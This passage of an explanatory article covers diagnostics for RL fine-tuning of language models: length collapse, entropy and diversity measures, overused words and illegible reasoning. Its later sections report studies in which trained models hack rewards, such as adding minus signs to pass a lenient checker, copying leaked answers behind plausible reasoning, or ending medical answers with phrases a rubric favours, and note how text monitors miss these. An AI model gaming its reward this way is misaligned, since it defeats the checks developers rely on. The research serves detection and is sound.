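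Their remedy is to reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. For small updates, progress is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the damage from noise is proportional to its square. Halving the rate therefore roughly halves progress but cuts the damage to a quarter. A rate ten times lower from the start kept the mismatch small, but it slowed learning during the early steps, when training was still safe.

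The researchers instead kept the normal rate at first, then halved it at regular intervals until it reached a tenth of its original value. They recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which length jumps. For the smaller model, they used an interval of 204 steps, so the rate fell to a half at step 204, a quarter at step 408 and an eighth at step 612, before reaching the minimum of a tenth. Training stayed stable, and the best accuracy was higher than with a constant rate.

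An interval of 125 steps also kept the smaller model stable, but 250 steps only delayed its collapse. For the larger model, 160 steps worked better than 100 or 204, and with 204 its accuracy on AIME 2024 declined. The smaller model collapsed somewhat later when trained on a quarter of the problems than on the full set, so the number of passes through the data is a poor guide to when the rate should fall.

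One correction weights each token by the ratio of the training software's probability to the sampling software's, and caps that weight. Like the reduced learning rate, it prevented the collapse, and adding the learning-rate schedule improved accuracy further. Most of the other corrections only delayed the collapse. Switching to a number format with finer resolution didn't prevent it either, but the schedule worked with that format too.

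A lead of 190 steps is long enough to act on. But Zhang and colleagues tested only two models, both from the Qwen3 family, on one kind of task. They chose the factor of 1.8 from the same runs they used to evaluate it, and they report no false-alarm rate. They also acknowledge that longer responses may improve performance. A developer who sees such a jump should therefore save a checkpoint, check the mismatch and gradient size, and consider a lower learning rate before thinking about ending the run.

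### Telling useful growth from waste

A simple measure of efficiency is the number of tokens the policy generates for each correct answer:

$$\text{tokens per correct answer} = \frac{\text{total tokens}}{\text{number of correct answers}} = \frac{\text{average length}}{\text{accuracy}}$$

Suppose a policy starts with 1,000-token responses and 20% accuracy, so it generates 5,000 tokens per correct answer. Later its responses average 3,000 tokens and its accuracy is 75%. It now generates 4,000 tokens per correct answer, even though its responses are three times as long. If length then rises to 4,500 tokens with no gain in accuracy, the figure rises to 6,000 and the latest growth looks wasteful. A developer may still accept a higher figure if the extra tokens let the policy solve problems it couldn't solve before.

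Tokens per correct answer can also improve while the text degenerates. In the distillation run where Cui and colleagues saw 99.4% of responses reach the length limit, the figure fell from about 590,000 to 151,000 because accuracy had started so low. The teacher needed about 16,000, so comparing the model with a good one on the same problems would have revealed the failure.

Average length includes responses cut off at the token limit, so it can rise even when finished responses get no longer. Suppose finished responses average 2,000 tokens and the limit is 8,000. If the share of responses cut off rises from 5% to 25%, average length rises from 2,300 to 3,500 tokens. The jump that Zhang and colleagues saw could have a similar cause. With their limit of 8,192 tokens, the average would rise from 1,000 to about 3,500 if 35% of responses began running to the limit and the rest still averaged 1,000.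 Plotting finished responses separately would distinguish this from a general shift toward longer reasoning.

The average length of finished responses can also mislead. If the longest responses start to exceed the length limit, they drop out of the average, which may then fall even though the policy is writing more. The average should therefore appear next to the truncation rate.

Another check is whether responses grow longer on easy problems. *Ring-Zero* tracked questions that the model answered correctly on its first attempt and found that the responses still kept growing as training continued, which it calls "length inertia". The extra tokens couldn't improve accuracy on those questions, but they might come from a habit that helps with harder ones. Tracking length on a fixed set of easy problems alongside accuracy on a fixed set of hard ones shows how many unneeded tokens the habit adds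 and whether it helps on harder problems.

The distribution of response lengths can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the average. Lee and colleagues examined Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia, on hard problems and found two distinct groups of responses. Those under 2,000 tokens were right 88% of the time, while those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens were right 0.6% of the time.

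Suppose a policy's short responses average 1,500 tokens and its long responses average 17,000, and accuracy within each group stays constant. If the share of long responses rises from 10% to 20%, average length rises from 3,050 to 4,600 tokens and overall accuracy falls from about 79% to 71%. The median length barely moves, because most responses are still short, but a histogram would show the long group growing.

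The Nemotron model may write at length because it is already stuck, so a limit of 2,000 tokens wouldn't necessarily make the longer responses correct. The pattern was present before Lee and colleagues trained the model, so their own RL run didn't cause it.

Comparing responses to the same prompt removes most of the effect of difficulty. Lee and colleagues flag a response if its length is more than two standard deviations above the average for its group. They used groups of 16, but the test can't work with very small groups, because in a group of $n$ responses, none can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the average. With four responses per prompt, the maximum is about 1.7, so the test wouldn't flag a response that ran to the length limit even if the other three stopped early.

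## Narrowing vocabulary and falling diversity

Comparing responses to the same prompt can also show whether the policy still produces varied output. RL fine-tuning usually reduces this variety, even in runs that go well, so a decline is weak evidence of a fault. A policy can start to overuse one word while its overall variety barely changes. Diversity can be measured in several ways, and the same run can look healthy by one measure and degenerate by another.

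### Measuring variety

Policy entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. At position $t$ it is

$$H_t = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over every token $a$ in the vocabulary. If two tokens have a probability of 50% each, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the split is 99% to 1%, it is only 0.06. Training software usually logs the average over all positions in the sampled responses.

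Counting distinct n-grams within one response detects repetition. To measure diversity across responses, a developer pools several responses to the same prompt and divides the number of distinct n-grams by the total number of n-grams.

Suppose a policy answers the question "How should I spend my afternoon?" four times. One answer is "Take a long walk and call an old friend", and the others replace "walk" with "bath", "swim" and "drive". The counts are:

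| Measure | Each response alone | All four together |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 9 of 9 | 12 of 36 |
| Distinct word pairs | 8 of 8 | 14 of 32 |

As with OpenAI's over-optimized summaries, no response repeats itself, but the pooled counts reveal a single template.

Like repetition scores for single responses, pooled counts need a correction for length. Suppose a writer picks words at random from a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely words. The expected number of distinct words in a text of $C$ words is

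$$V\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]$$

A writer who picks words uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 would be expected to use about 394 distinct words in a text of 500 words and 865 in a text of 2,000. The share of distinct words falls from 0.79 to 0.43, although the way the writer chooses words hasn't changed. Dividing the actual number of distinct n-grams by the expected number removes this effect of length. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind, averaged over n-grams of one to five tokens.

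Self-BLEU compares the responses with one another using BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Each response is scored in turn, with all the others as references. In the example, each response shares 8 of its 9 words, 6 of its 8 word pairs, 4 of its 7 triples and 2 of its 6 four-word sequences with the others. These fractions average 0.64. Four identical responses would score 1, so a rising Self-BLEU means falling diversity.

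A developer can't tell from the logged average entropy per token how many different responses a policy still writes. Suppose a policy's responses are nine words long, with one token per word, and differ only in the fourth word, which is one of four equally likely choices. The entropy is log 4 at that word and zero elsewhere, which averages 0.14 nats over the nine words and the EOS token. Another policy with a slightly lower average of 0.12 nats over a 1,000-token solution has a total of 120 nats, enough for an astronomical number of different solutions. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) therefore separates the entropy of a complete response from the average per token.

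Overuse of a particular word is a separate problem. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression with only a weak connection to what the situation calls for. They note that frequency alone can't identify a tic, since technical terms often need repeating, and recommend comparing the model's output with text written for a similar purpose and audience. Every answer in the example mentions a friend, but whether that is a tic depends on how often people would mention one when answering the same question.

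A developer without access to the model's probabilities can estimate entropy from the text. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, does this with

$$\hat{H} = \frac{n \log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Lambda_i}$$

where $n$ is the number of words and $\Lambda_i$ is the length of the shortest sequence starting at word $i$ that has not appeared earlier in the text. Repetition makes these sequences longer and the estimate smaller. Mitchell repeatedly fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on its own output, without RL, and the estimate fell as phrases began to recur. But across responses from the model before any of this training, the estimate had almost no correlation with the model's own entropy. The main reason was that the model's entropy depended heavily on the topic. The method also scores one document at a time, so it would miss the four similar answers above.

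### Why diversity falls in healthy runs

RL tends to lower entropy because it mostly reinforces tokens that are already likely. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 80% and a second token 20%, for an entropy of 0.50 nats. An update that multiplies the first token's odds by 1.65 raises its probability to 87% and lowers the entropy to 0.39. The same update applied to the second token raises its probability to 29% and the entropy to 0.60. Updates of the first kind are more common because a competent policy's correct answers consist mostly of likely tokens.

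For small updates, Yu and colleagues use a general approximation:

$$\Delta H_t \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \Delta z(a)\big)$$

Here $z(a)$ is the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, and $\Delta z(a)$ is how much the update changes it. Entropy falls when the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones. In the runs that did not fail, the formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between neighbouring checkpoints 95.5% of the time.

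Clipping adds to the effect. With the usual upper limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96% before it stops contributing to the update, but a token at 1% can only rise to 1.2%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* compares several limits in GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Entropy fell steeply with the standard limits but increased when only the upper limit was raised to 28%, as in *DAPO*.

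Diversity can still decline with the higher limit. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model for 200 steps, once with GRPO and once with DAPO. At several checkpoints, they sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training problems and measured three kinds of diversity. For lexical diversity, they counted distinct n-grams and corrected for length. For logical diversity, they used a classifier that judges whether one response follows from another or contradicts it. For semantic diversity, they converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the lists were. All three fell steadily under both algorithms.

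Much of this narrowing occurred in the mathematics. The researchers counted three-token sequences that appeared in at least half of the responses to a problem. Some restated the question and others were stock phrases such as "To solve this problem", but sequences from algebraic steps increased fastest. Between training steps 50 and 200, the number of shared algebraic sequences rose from 856 to 4,673 on training problems and from 840 to 3,476 on problems the model had not trained on. Most problems still had between two and four recurring solution patterns, so the policy had not converged on a single derivation.

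Responses to training problems converge faster than responses to other problems, so Zhang and colleagues could use the similarity of a model's responses to guess which problems it had trained on. They tested four published reasoning models, including those from *DAPO* and *JustRL*. Given one training problem and one other problem, the method identified the training problem 66% to 76% of the time. The models were successful, which suggests that convergence is an ordinary result of RL. But the comparison problems came mainly from hard competitions, and hard problems may produce more varied answers anyway. To track diversity over a run, developers should use a fixed set of problems that the policy never trains on, because a fall in diversity on the training problems partly reflects training on those particular problems.

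Other studies also find that a decline is normal. In *VIMPO* (2026), entropy fell almost continuously under two versions of GRPO with an accurate checker. Khatri and colleagues found that it fell in all their experiments, across different batch sizes, response lengths and model sizes. *BODHI* (2026) compares RL with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one. In all four model families tested, the RL-trained models' continuations varied less in meaning than those of the distilled models.

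*BODHI* also used mazes to distinguish useful certainty from lost variety. The RL-trained model solved more mazes than the distilled one and was more certain in corridors, where the only sensible move is forward. But when the researchers blocked invalid moves for both models, the distilled model did better, probably because it still explored more of the valid routes.

Entropy and text diversity usually fall together. *Revisiting Entropy* tracked both through four runs, three of which had an added term in the objective that raised or lowered entropy. The average rank correlation between entropy and n-gram diversity was 0.88. The link is probably real, at least for this model. Any two quantities that decline over time will correlate, but in one run the added term made entropy climb late in training, and n-gram diversity followed a similar path.

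A decline in entropy is normal but not necessary for progress. In another run, the researchers added an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below its level before training. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept improving and finished higher than in the run without the bonus.

### Entropy is a poor guide to quality

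Verma calls entropy "the single most useful diagnostic in RL". It can show that a policy has stopped exploring, but in several experiments it was a poor indicator of how good the policy was.

Khatri and colleagues compared two runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 rollouts per update. The runs' entropy curves were nearly identical step for step, but the larger-batch run scored higher on separate benchmarks at every stage. Its projected final pass rate was 0.645, compared with 0.610 for the smaller-batch run. Its lead at any given step isn't surprising, because it saw 2.7 times as many rollouts per step. But a developer watching only entropy could not have told the two runs apart.

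In *Revisiting Entropy*, which trained a model only on mathematics, the relationship between entropy and average accuracy depended on the benchmark. The rank correlation was −0.89 on a set of programming problems, 0.63 on an instruction-following test, and between −0.15 and 0.42 on five sets of mathematics problems. A rule that stopped training when entropy fell too low might therefore help with one skill and hurt another.

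The same paper shows why the choice of accuracy measure matters. The researchers trained one model on about 17,000 problems and another on 616 problems that closely resembled one another. The table gives averages over the five sets of mathematics problems, with entropy from the final step and accuracy from the best checkpoint.

| Model | Entropy | Average accuracy | At least one of 64 answers correct |
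|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| Trained on 17,000 problems | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Trained on 616 similar problems | 0.024 | 45.1% | 69.6% |

The second trained model had only a fifth of the entropy, yet its average accuracy was slightly higher. However, it lost breadth, and with 64 attempts per problem it solved barely more problems than the model had before training. This loss matters to someone who samples many answers and keeps the best, though not to someone who needs only one answer per question. Tracking both average accuracy and the share of problems solved in 64 attempts can reveal it during training.

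Yu and colleagues found no stable relationship between entropy and accuracy either. They trained models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters with six RL methods on the same 8,000 problems. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but its models still solved 61% and 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems. Clip-Cov, the best method for the smaller model, finished with one of the lowest entropies, but on the larger model its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000 as responses grew to the length limit. They ran each method only once per model, so the rankings may partly reflect chance.

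Their explanation is that average entropy combines different kinds of uncertainty. Let $p$ be the share of correct answers, and let $H_+$ and $H_-$ be the average token entropies of correct and incorrect answers. Then, for a single problem,

$$H = p\,H_+ + (1 - p)\,H_-$$

Average entropy can fall simply because the policy gets more answers right. Suppose correct answers have an entropy of 0.2 nats and incorrect ones 0.5. If the policy gets 40% of its answers right, the average is 0.38. If it improves to 80%, the average falls to 0.26, although neither kind of answer has become less varied. Incorrect answers did have higher entropy in all 12 trained models, though a stricter comparison on shared questions left two of the differences uncertain. A developer can remove much of this effect by logging the entropy of correct and incorrect answers separately.

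Even among correct answers, entropy reflects variety in both method and wording. Yu and colleagues grouped valid solutions by method and calculated the effective number of methods, $e$ raised to the power of the entropy over the groups. Four equally common methods give a value of 4, but the value drops to 1.8 if one method accounts for 85% of the solutions and the other three for 5% each. This number fell to some extent in every trained model for which they could report it. Models that kept more methods also tended to solve more problems when allowed many attempts, but the researchers describe this result as exploratory.

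### When entropy rises

Entropy can also be too high. Verma describes a healthy policy as one that puts most of its probability on a few likely tokens while keeping some alternatives open. If probability spreads over too many tokens, the output approaches random text. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning tasks, where entropy can increase because the policy spreads its probability over invalid answers.

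In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO. In their preliminary experiments, entropy fell at first, then began to rise after about 150 steps, and the model collapsed soon afterwards in every run. A stronger KL penalty delayed the collapse but also slowed learning.

Other measurements suggest that unstable updates caused these failures. The gradients grew steadily, as did the share of tokens whose probabilities moved outside the clipping range. Jaghouar and colleagues found that gradient growth often came before more severe instability. Capping the size of each gradient at a value between 0.05 and 0.1 delayed the instability without slowing learning much. They used a cap of 0.1 in their main runs, where the reward for correct answers rose substantially.

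The researchers don't say how many steps passed between the rise in entropy and the collapse, so it is unclear how much warning the rise gives. A rise can also be harmless. In *Revisiting Entropy*, entropy also fell and then rose in the run with the adaptive entropy bonus, but that run finished with better accuracy than the ordinary run. Its objective was designed to push entropy up. A rise that the objective doesn't explain is more concerning, especially if the gradients are growing too. A developer who uses entropy to decide when to return to an earlier checkpoint would need an upper limit as well as a lower one.

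### Overused words and OpenAI's goblins

Many readers associate words such as "delve", "intricacies" and "meticulous" with text from language models. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarizes research into why models overuse these words. Differences in model architecture, tokenization and training data did not explain the overuse, but it was consistent with RL from human feedback. A later study of a Llama model linked it to human feedback more directly. Wu and colleagues, who are more cautious about the early work, consider training on human preferences a plausible contributor but say the exact mechanism is unsettled.

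OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the clearest account of how a reward can spread the use of a word. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to examine its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

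Staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the words were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose at the time. Its instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. These figures imply that Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses, on average.

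OpenAI then compared outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions increased with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, if goblins went from 10 to 20 per thousand Nerdy responses, they might have gone from 1 to 2 per ten thousand others. The words also entered later training data because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of the GPT-5.5 examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions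 of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Employees who tested it in the coding tool Codex immediately noticed its mentions of goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

The case fits the behavioural sense of reward hacking fairly well, since a surface feature earned reward without making the answer more useful. It is harder to call it over-optimization, because OpenAI doesn't report that answers became worse overall. It says a single "little goblin" could even be charming, but the goblins appeared too often.

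OpenAI contrasts the goblins with faults that appear as a falling test score or a spike in a training metric. General measures of diversity would probably have missed the goblins too. OpenAI doesn't give the word's original frequency, but suppose that one word in a million was "goblin". A rise of 175% would bring that to 2.75 in a million. If the entropy of the overall word distribution is about 7 nats, the change would add roughly 0.00001 nats. Diversity would go up slightly because a rare word had become less rare. The count of distinct words wouldn't change if the sample already contained "goblin".

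Even a small reward can make such a word much more common over a long run. If each training step makes it 1% more frequent, its frequency rises by 175% in about 100 steps and a thousandfold in about 700. The growth would slow once additional mentions no longer increased the reward, but by then the word could be in most responses.

Reading rollouts would not reliably catch the early stages. Suppose the word appears in one response in 10,000 and then becomes 175% more frequent. Someone who reads 500 responses after the rise has only about a 13% chance of seeing it. A better test is to count every word in a large sample of the policy's responses and in the reference model's responses to the same prompts. With 10,000 responses from each model, the expected counts are 1 and about 3, a difference that could easily be chance. With a million from each, they are 100 and 275, which is almost certainly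 a real change. ChatGPT has enough traffic for such a count, but most training runs don't produce that many responses to comparable prompts.

Testing every word also produces false alarms. If a harmless word has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing the threshold, testing a vocabulary of 50,000 words will flag about 50 harmless ones. Someone then has to read the flagged words in context, as OpenAI did with the frogs. Comparing the rewards for responses with and without each flagged word would narrow the list further and point to the cause.

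### Gibberish with a readable answer

Some strange tokens have no connection to the surrounding text. *Rubric Curriculum RL* reports that models trained directly on a self-verification signal inserted non-English tokens into their stories. In one example, a string of symbols appears where a newspaper's name should be. The paper treats this as reward hacking.

Such tokens can also spread without earning any reward. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes brief bursts of random tokens that interrupt a model's reasoning, after which the model continues normally. If it reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the random tokens along with the rest of the response.

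The developers looked for these bursts by flagging rare tokens whose log-probability under the model was at least 2 nats below what it would be if all tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that means a probability below about 1.4 in a million. They found the test useful for monitoring but too inaccurate for deciding which responses to exclude from training.

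Unreadable reasoning can precede a clear answer, so a developer who checks only final answers may miss it. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 models and reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When Jose cut it off at the point where it became illegible, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the models got some benefit from the rest. But the cut may also have removed readable reasoning that came later, so the result doesn't prove that the gibberish itself was useful.

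A later test found that much of R1's gibberish probably came from the servers that ran it. Jose had used R1 through a service that passes requests to outside hosting companies. The researcher nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran the same code on the same 100 science questions with a different host. A language model graded the reasoning both times, with higher scores for less legible text:

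| | Original host | Different host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. None of the second host's responses scored above 5, and nostalgebraist found none of them meaningfully illegible. The difference in accuracy was largest on the questions where the original reasoning had been worst, with 78% of answers incorrect on the first host and 48% on the second. A faulty setup at the first host can explain this gap, but reduced numerical precision can't easily do so, because both hosts apparently ran the model at the same precision.

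Jose replied that the new results were convincing and that bad server setups had contaminated his own. He also said the grader had given some legible but difficult reasoning too high a score. He still thought some of the paper's other findings were interesting, including the evidence that models make some use of illegible reasoning. He thought the QwQ results might depend less on the host. The new test covered only R1, so it doesn't settle the question for the other models.

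The same mistake can happen during training, where separate software samples the rollouts. If gibberish appears, a developer can load the same checkpoint into a second sampling engine and run the same prompts at the same temperature. If the text becomes readable, the sampling software is the likely cause, and changing the reward won't help. If the gibberish remains, the next step is to run the same prompts on the reference model.

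## How reliably the signs reveal over-optimization and reward hacking

After ruling out a faulty sampling engine, a developer still has to decide whether odd text means that the policy's answers are getting worse. The case for reading it that way is an argument in four steps:

1. Optimization moves the policy away from the reference model.
2. Beyond some distance, true quality falls.
3. That distance shows in the text.
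4. So degenerate text is a warning of lost quality.

Even if the first three steps are true, step 4 follows only if degenerate text is also rare in runs where quality holds up and appears before quality starts to fall.

### How far the policy moves, and in which direction

Step 1 is nearly true by definition. But healthy training also raises KL, so the question is whether bad runs move differently from good ones.

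*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the weight changes in hacking runs and clean runs. The dominant singular directions of these changes, roughly the directions in which an update alters the weights most, shifted much more during training in the hacking runs than in the clean ones. The direction of a policy's weight changes may therefore matter more than their size.

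*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures distance inside the reward model, which converts each response into a list of numbers $z$. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $z$ over responses from the model before RL. If $z$ were a single number, $D$ would be how many standard deviations a response lies from the average. Hacked responses had much larger distances than ordinary responses from the same RL-trained models, which stayed close to the pre-RL ones. GPT-4 had labelled the hacked responses by looking for common patterns of hacking, so the result covers hacks that a reader can recognise and may not extend to subtler ones.

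The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted support step 2 well, but it depends on the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, or list of criteria, and the reward depended on which criteria a second language model, the verifier, judged the answer to meet. They compared a weak verifier with a strong one, keeping all other training settings the same. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level until the end of training.

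Hacking also began long before the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the weak verifier had only just started to credit and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. In the medical run, this share was already 39% at the first measurement and rose to 65%. For much of that time, the answers were still improving on HealthBench. A sign of hacking and a sign of falling quality could therefore appear hundreds of steps apart and both be correct.

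### The case for the signs

The best evidence for step 3 comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with a standard version of PPO. The reward rose and the training loss settled, so the usual charts looked healthy, but the policy's win rate against the model it started from fell. The researchers concluded that the policy had learned fixed patterns that the reward model scored too highly, and called this "pattern collapse".

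Other measurements did change when the reward and human judgment diverged. KL rose, responses grew longer, and perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how hard the policy finds it to predict its own text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

If the policy gives every token in a response a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. At 0.5 it is 2. An alarm for high perplexity would have missed the collapse, because the collapsed model assigned very high probability to its stock patterns. The logarithm of perplexity, averaged over the policy's own samples, estimates the policy's entropy per token. Falling perplexity is therefore much the same observation as falling entropy, which is normal in runs that go well.

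The growth in length probably comes from the reward model. Zheng and colleagues read the Chinese test pairs where its scores differed most from human judgments. In every pair, it gave the higher score to a notably longer answer, often one with invented facts. A chart of response length would show the extra length but not the invented facts.

The loss of quality did show in text statistics here, and Zheng and colleagues reasonably recommended watching these measurements alongside the reward. The case is weaker evidence for an early warning, because they found the measurements by comparing good and bad runs after the fact and don't report how far ahead of the win rate any of them moved. Length and perplexity also changed in the same way early in training under every method they tried, including the two that stayed stable longest (a KL penalty and an entropy penalty). A developer therefore could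 not have used an early shift to predict which runs would fail. The relationship between reward and the square root of KL, which earlier work had described as roughly linear, also appeared weak in models of this size.

### A decline in quality with late text signs

Unlike Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the more recent *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured a gold reward at regular intervals. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model against medical rubrics and tested it every 20 steps on HealthBench-Hard, whose questions did not appear in training. Two models graded each answer, the proxy that supplied the training reward and a stronger model that served as the gold judge. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a second run, on science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points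 from its peak to about 46% at step 600.

Late in training, the answers degenerated largely into repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. Every late answer in the science run reached the length limit. Policy entropy in that run averaged 0.295 between steps 300 and 600, compared with 0.347 in a run with the researchers' remedy, which leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step.

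None of these observations comes from before the peak. The entropy average starts at step 300, and the paper doesn't say when the templates appeared or when answers began to hit the limit. Logs from around step 200 might or might not have shown an earlier change. Some of the truncation may have caused the decline instead of warning of it, since an answer that fills up with headings and gets cut off can't score well with a careful judge.

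Entropy was also a poor measure here of how much quality a run had lost. The science runs with the remedy had higher entropy and more varied answers, but their gold scores fell by 16.4 and 18.0 points. A developer who saw no collapse into templates in those runs might have concluded that quality had not fallen.

Yang and colleagues ran almost every configuration only once, and their gold judge is a language model. They point out that a constant bias in the judge could shift the gold curve up or down but couldn't make it fall while the proxy rises. A judge whose errors change with the policy's style could produce that pattern, so it matters that they also read answers from late in training.

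### Hacking behind plausible text

In some runs, the text never degenerates. Wang, Joshi and colleagues studied implicit reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole while its written reasoning looks like honest work, in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025). They planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. In one, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. A model trained with the second loophole worked through a problem about arranging books on a shelf, arrived at 115,200, and put a minus sign in front of its final answer.

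Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained matching models without the loopholes, so they could compare hacking and non-hacking runs directly. On the mathematics task with leaked answers, both policies moved away from the reference model, and their reasoning length and KL penalty term changed in similar ways. This is a direct counterexample to step 3, at least for these two measurements, because neither distinguished the hacking run from the non-hacking one.

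Reading the reasoning worked only somewhat better. The researchers gave it to a larger language model, with 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for code, and asked whether it showed signs of cheating. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that set off an alarm):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

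For a model trained entirely on data with leaked answers, the monitor's F1 score levelled off near 0.7 in mathematics but stayed below 0.1 in code, where the model wrote convincing explanations for solutions it had copied.

Their own method, TRACE, tests behaviour instead. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer each time, and averages the rewards. A model that has copied a leaked answer can often give it long before its reasoning reaches it. With cuts at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the reasoning, such a model might earn 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.92, while an honest solver might earn 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, for an average of 0.36. TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1 on the same mathematics task and about 0.6 on the code. It uses the initial model's score as the threshold for hacking, which assumes that this model doesn't already hack.

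In one of these experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a checker that passed any program containing the word "else" stopped writing out its reasoning altogether. This hack was easy to see, and a chart of response length would probably have revealed it, but detecting the minus signs would have required counting negative answers.

Text monitors also tend to detect hacking late. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, repeated the leaked-answer experiment and tested checkpoints from the start of training. Before hacking became dominant at step 20, the text monitor's F1 was at most 0.43 and TRACE's was at most 0.53. Their method computes how the model's weights would change if it trained on a given response, then sorts responses into two groups by the direction of that change. A person labels each group after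 reading 16 examples. The method detected hacking reliably from the earliest checkpoints, but its accuracy dropped once more than 90% of responses were hacked and the two groups became very uneven in size.

A reader who sees one response at a time can also miss a hack that is plainly visible in the text. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and medical tasks. They added a bonus of up to 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a reassuring closing phrase, a passage praising the answer, or a fixed three-part format. Each of the eight runs had one such bias, and in six of them the policy learned to exploit it.

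When nearly every medical answer starts ending with a kind phrase, only a comparison between early and late checkpoints reveals the fault, because each answer looks fine on its own. When the researchers had a language model read three responses at each of 16 steps, it missed the hacking in three of the six hacked runs. Giving it the proxy scores as well didn't reduce the misses. General measures of repetition would probably do no better, for the same reason they would have missed OpenAI's goblins.

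The biases that the policy exploited earliest were also the hardest to recognise as faults. Wang, Hao and colleagues computed an odds ratio between each feature and good answers over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Features with a ratio around 1, meaning no association, took over between steps 68 and 116. Self-praise, which was less common in good answers (0.53 and 0.57), took over only after step 450. Training can reinforce a harmless habit that appears in good answers along with the answers themselves, and the problem is hard to see until the habit is in almost every answer.

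### False alarms

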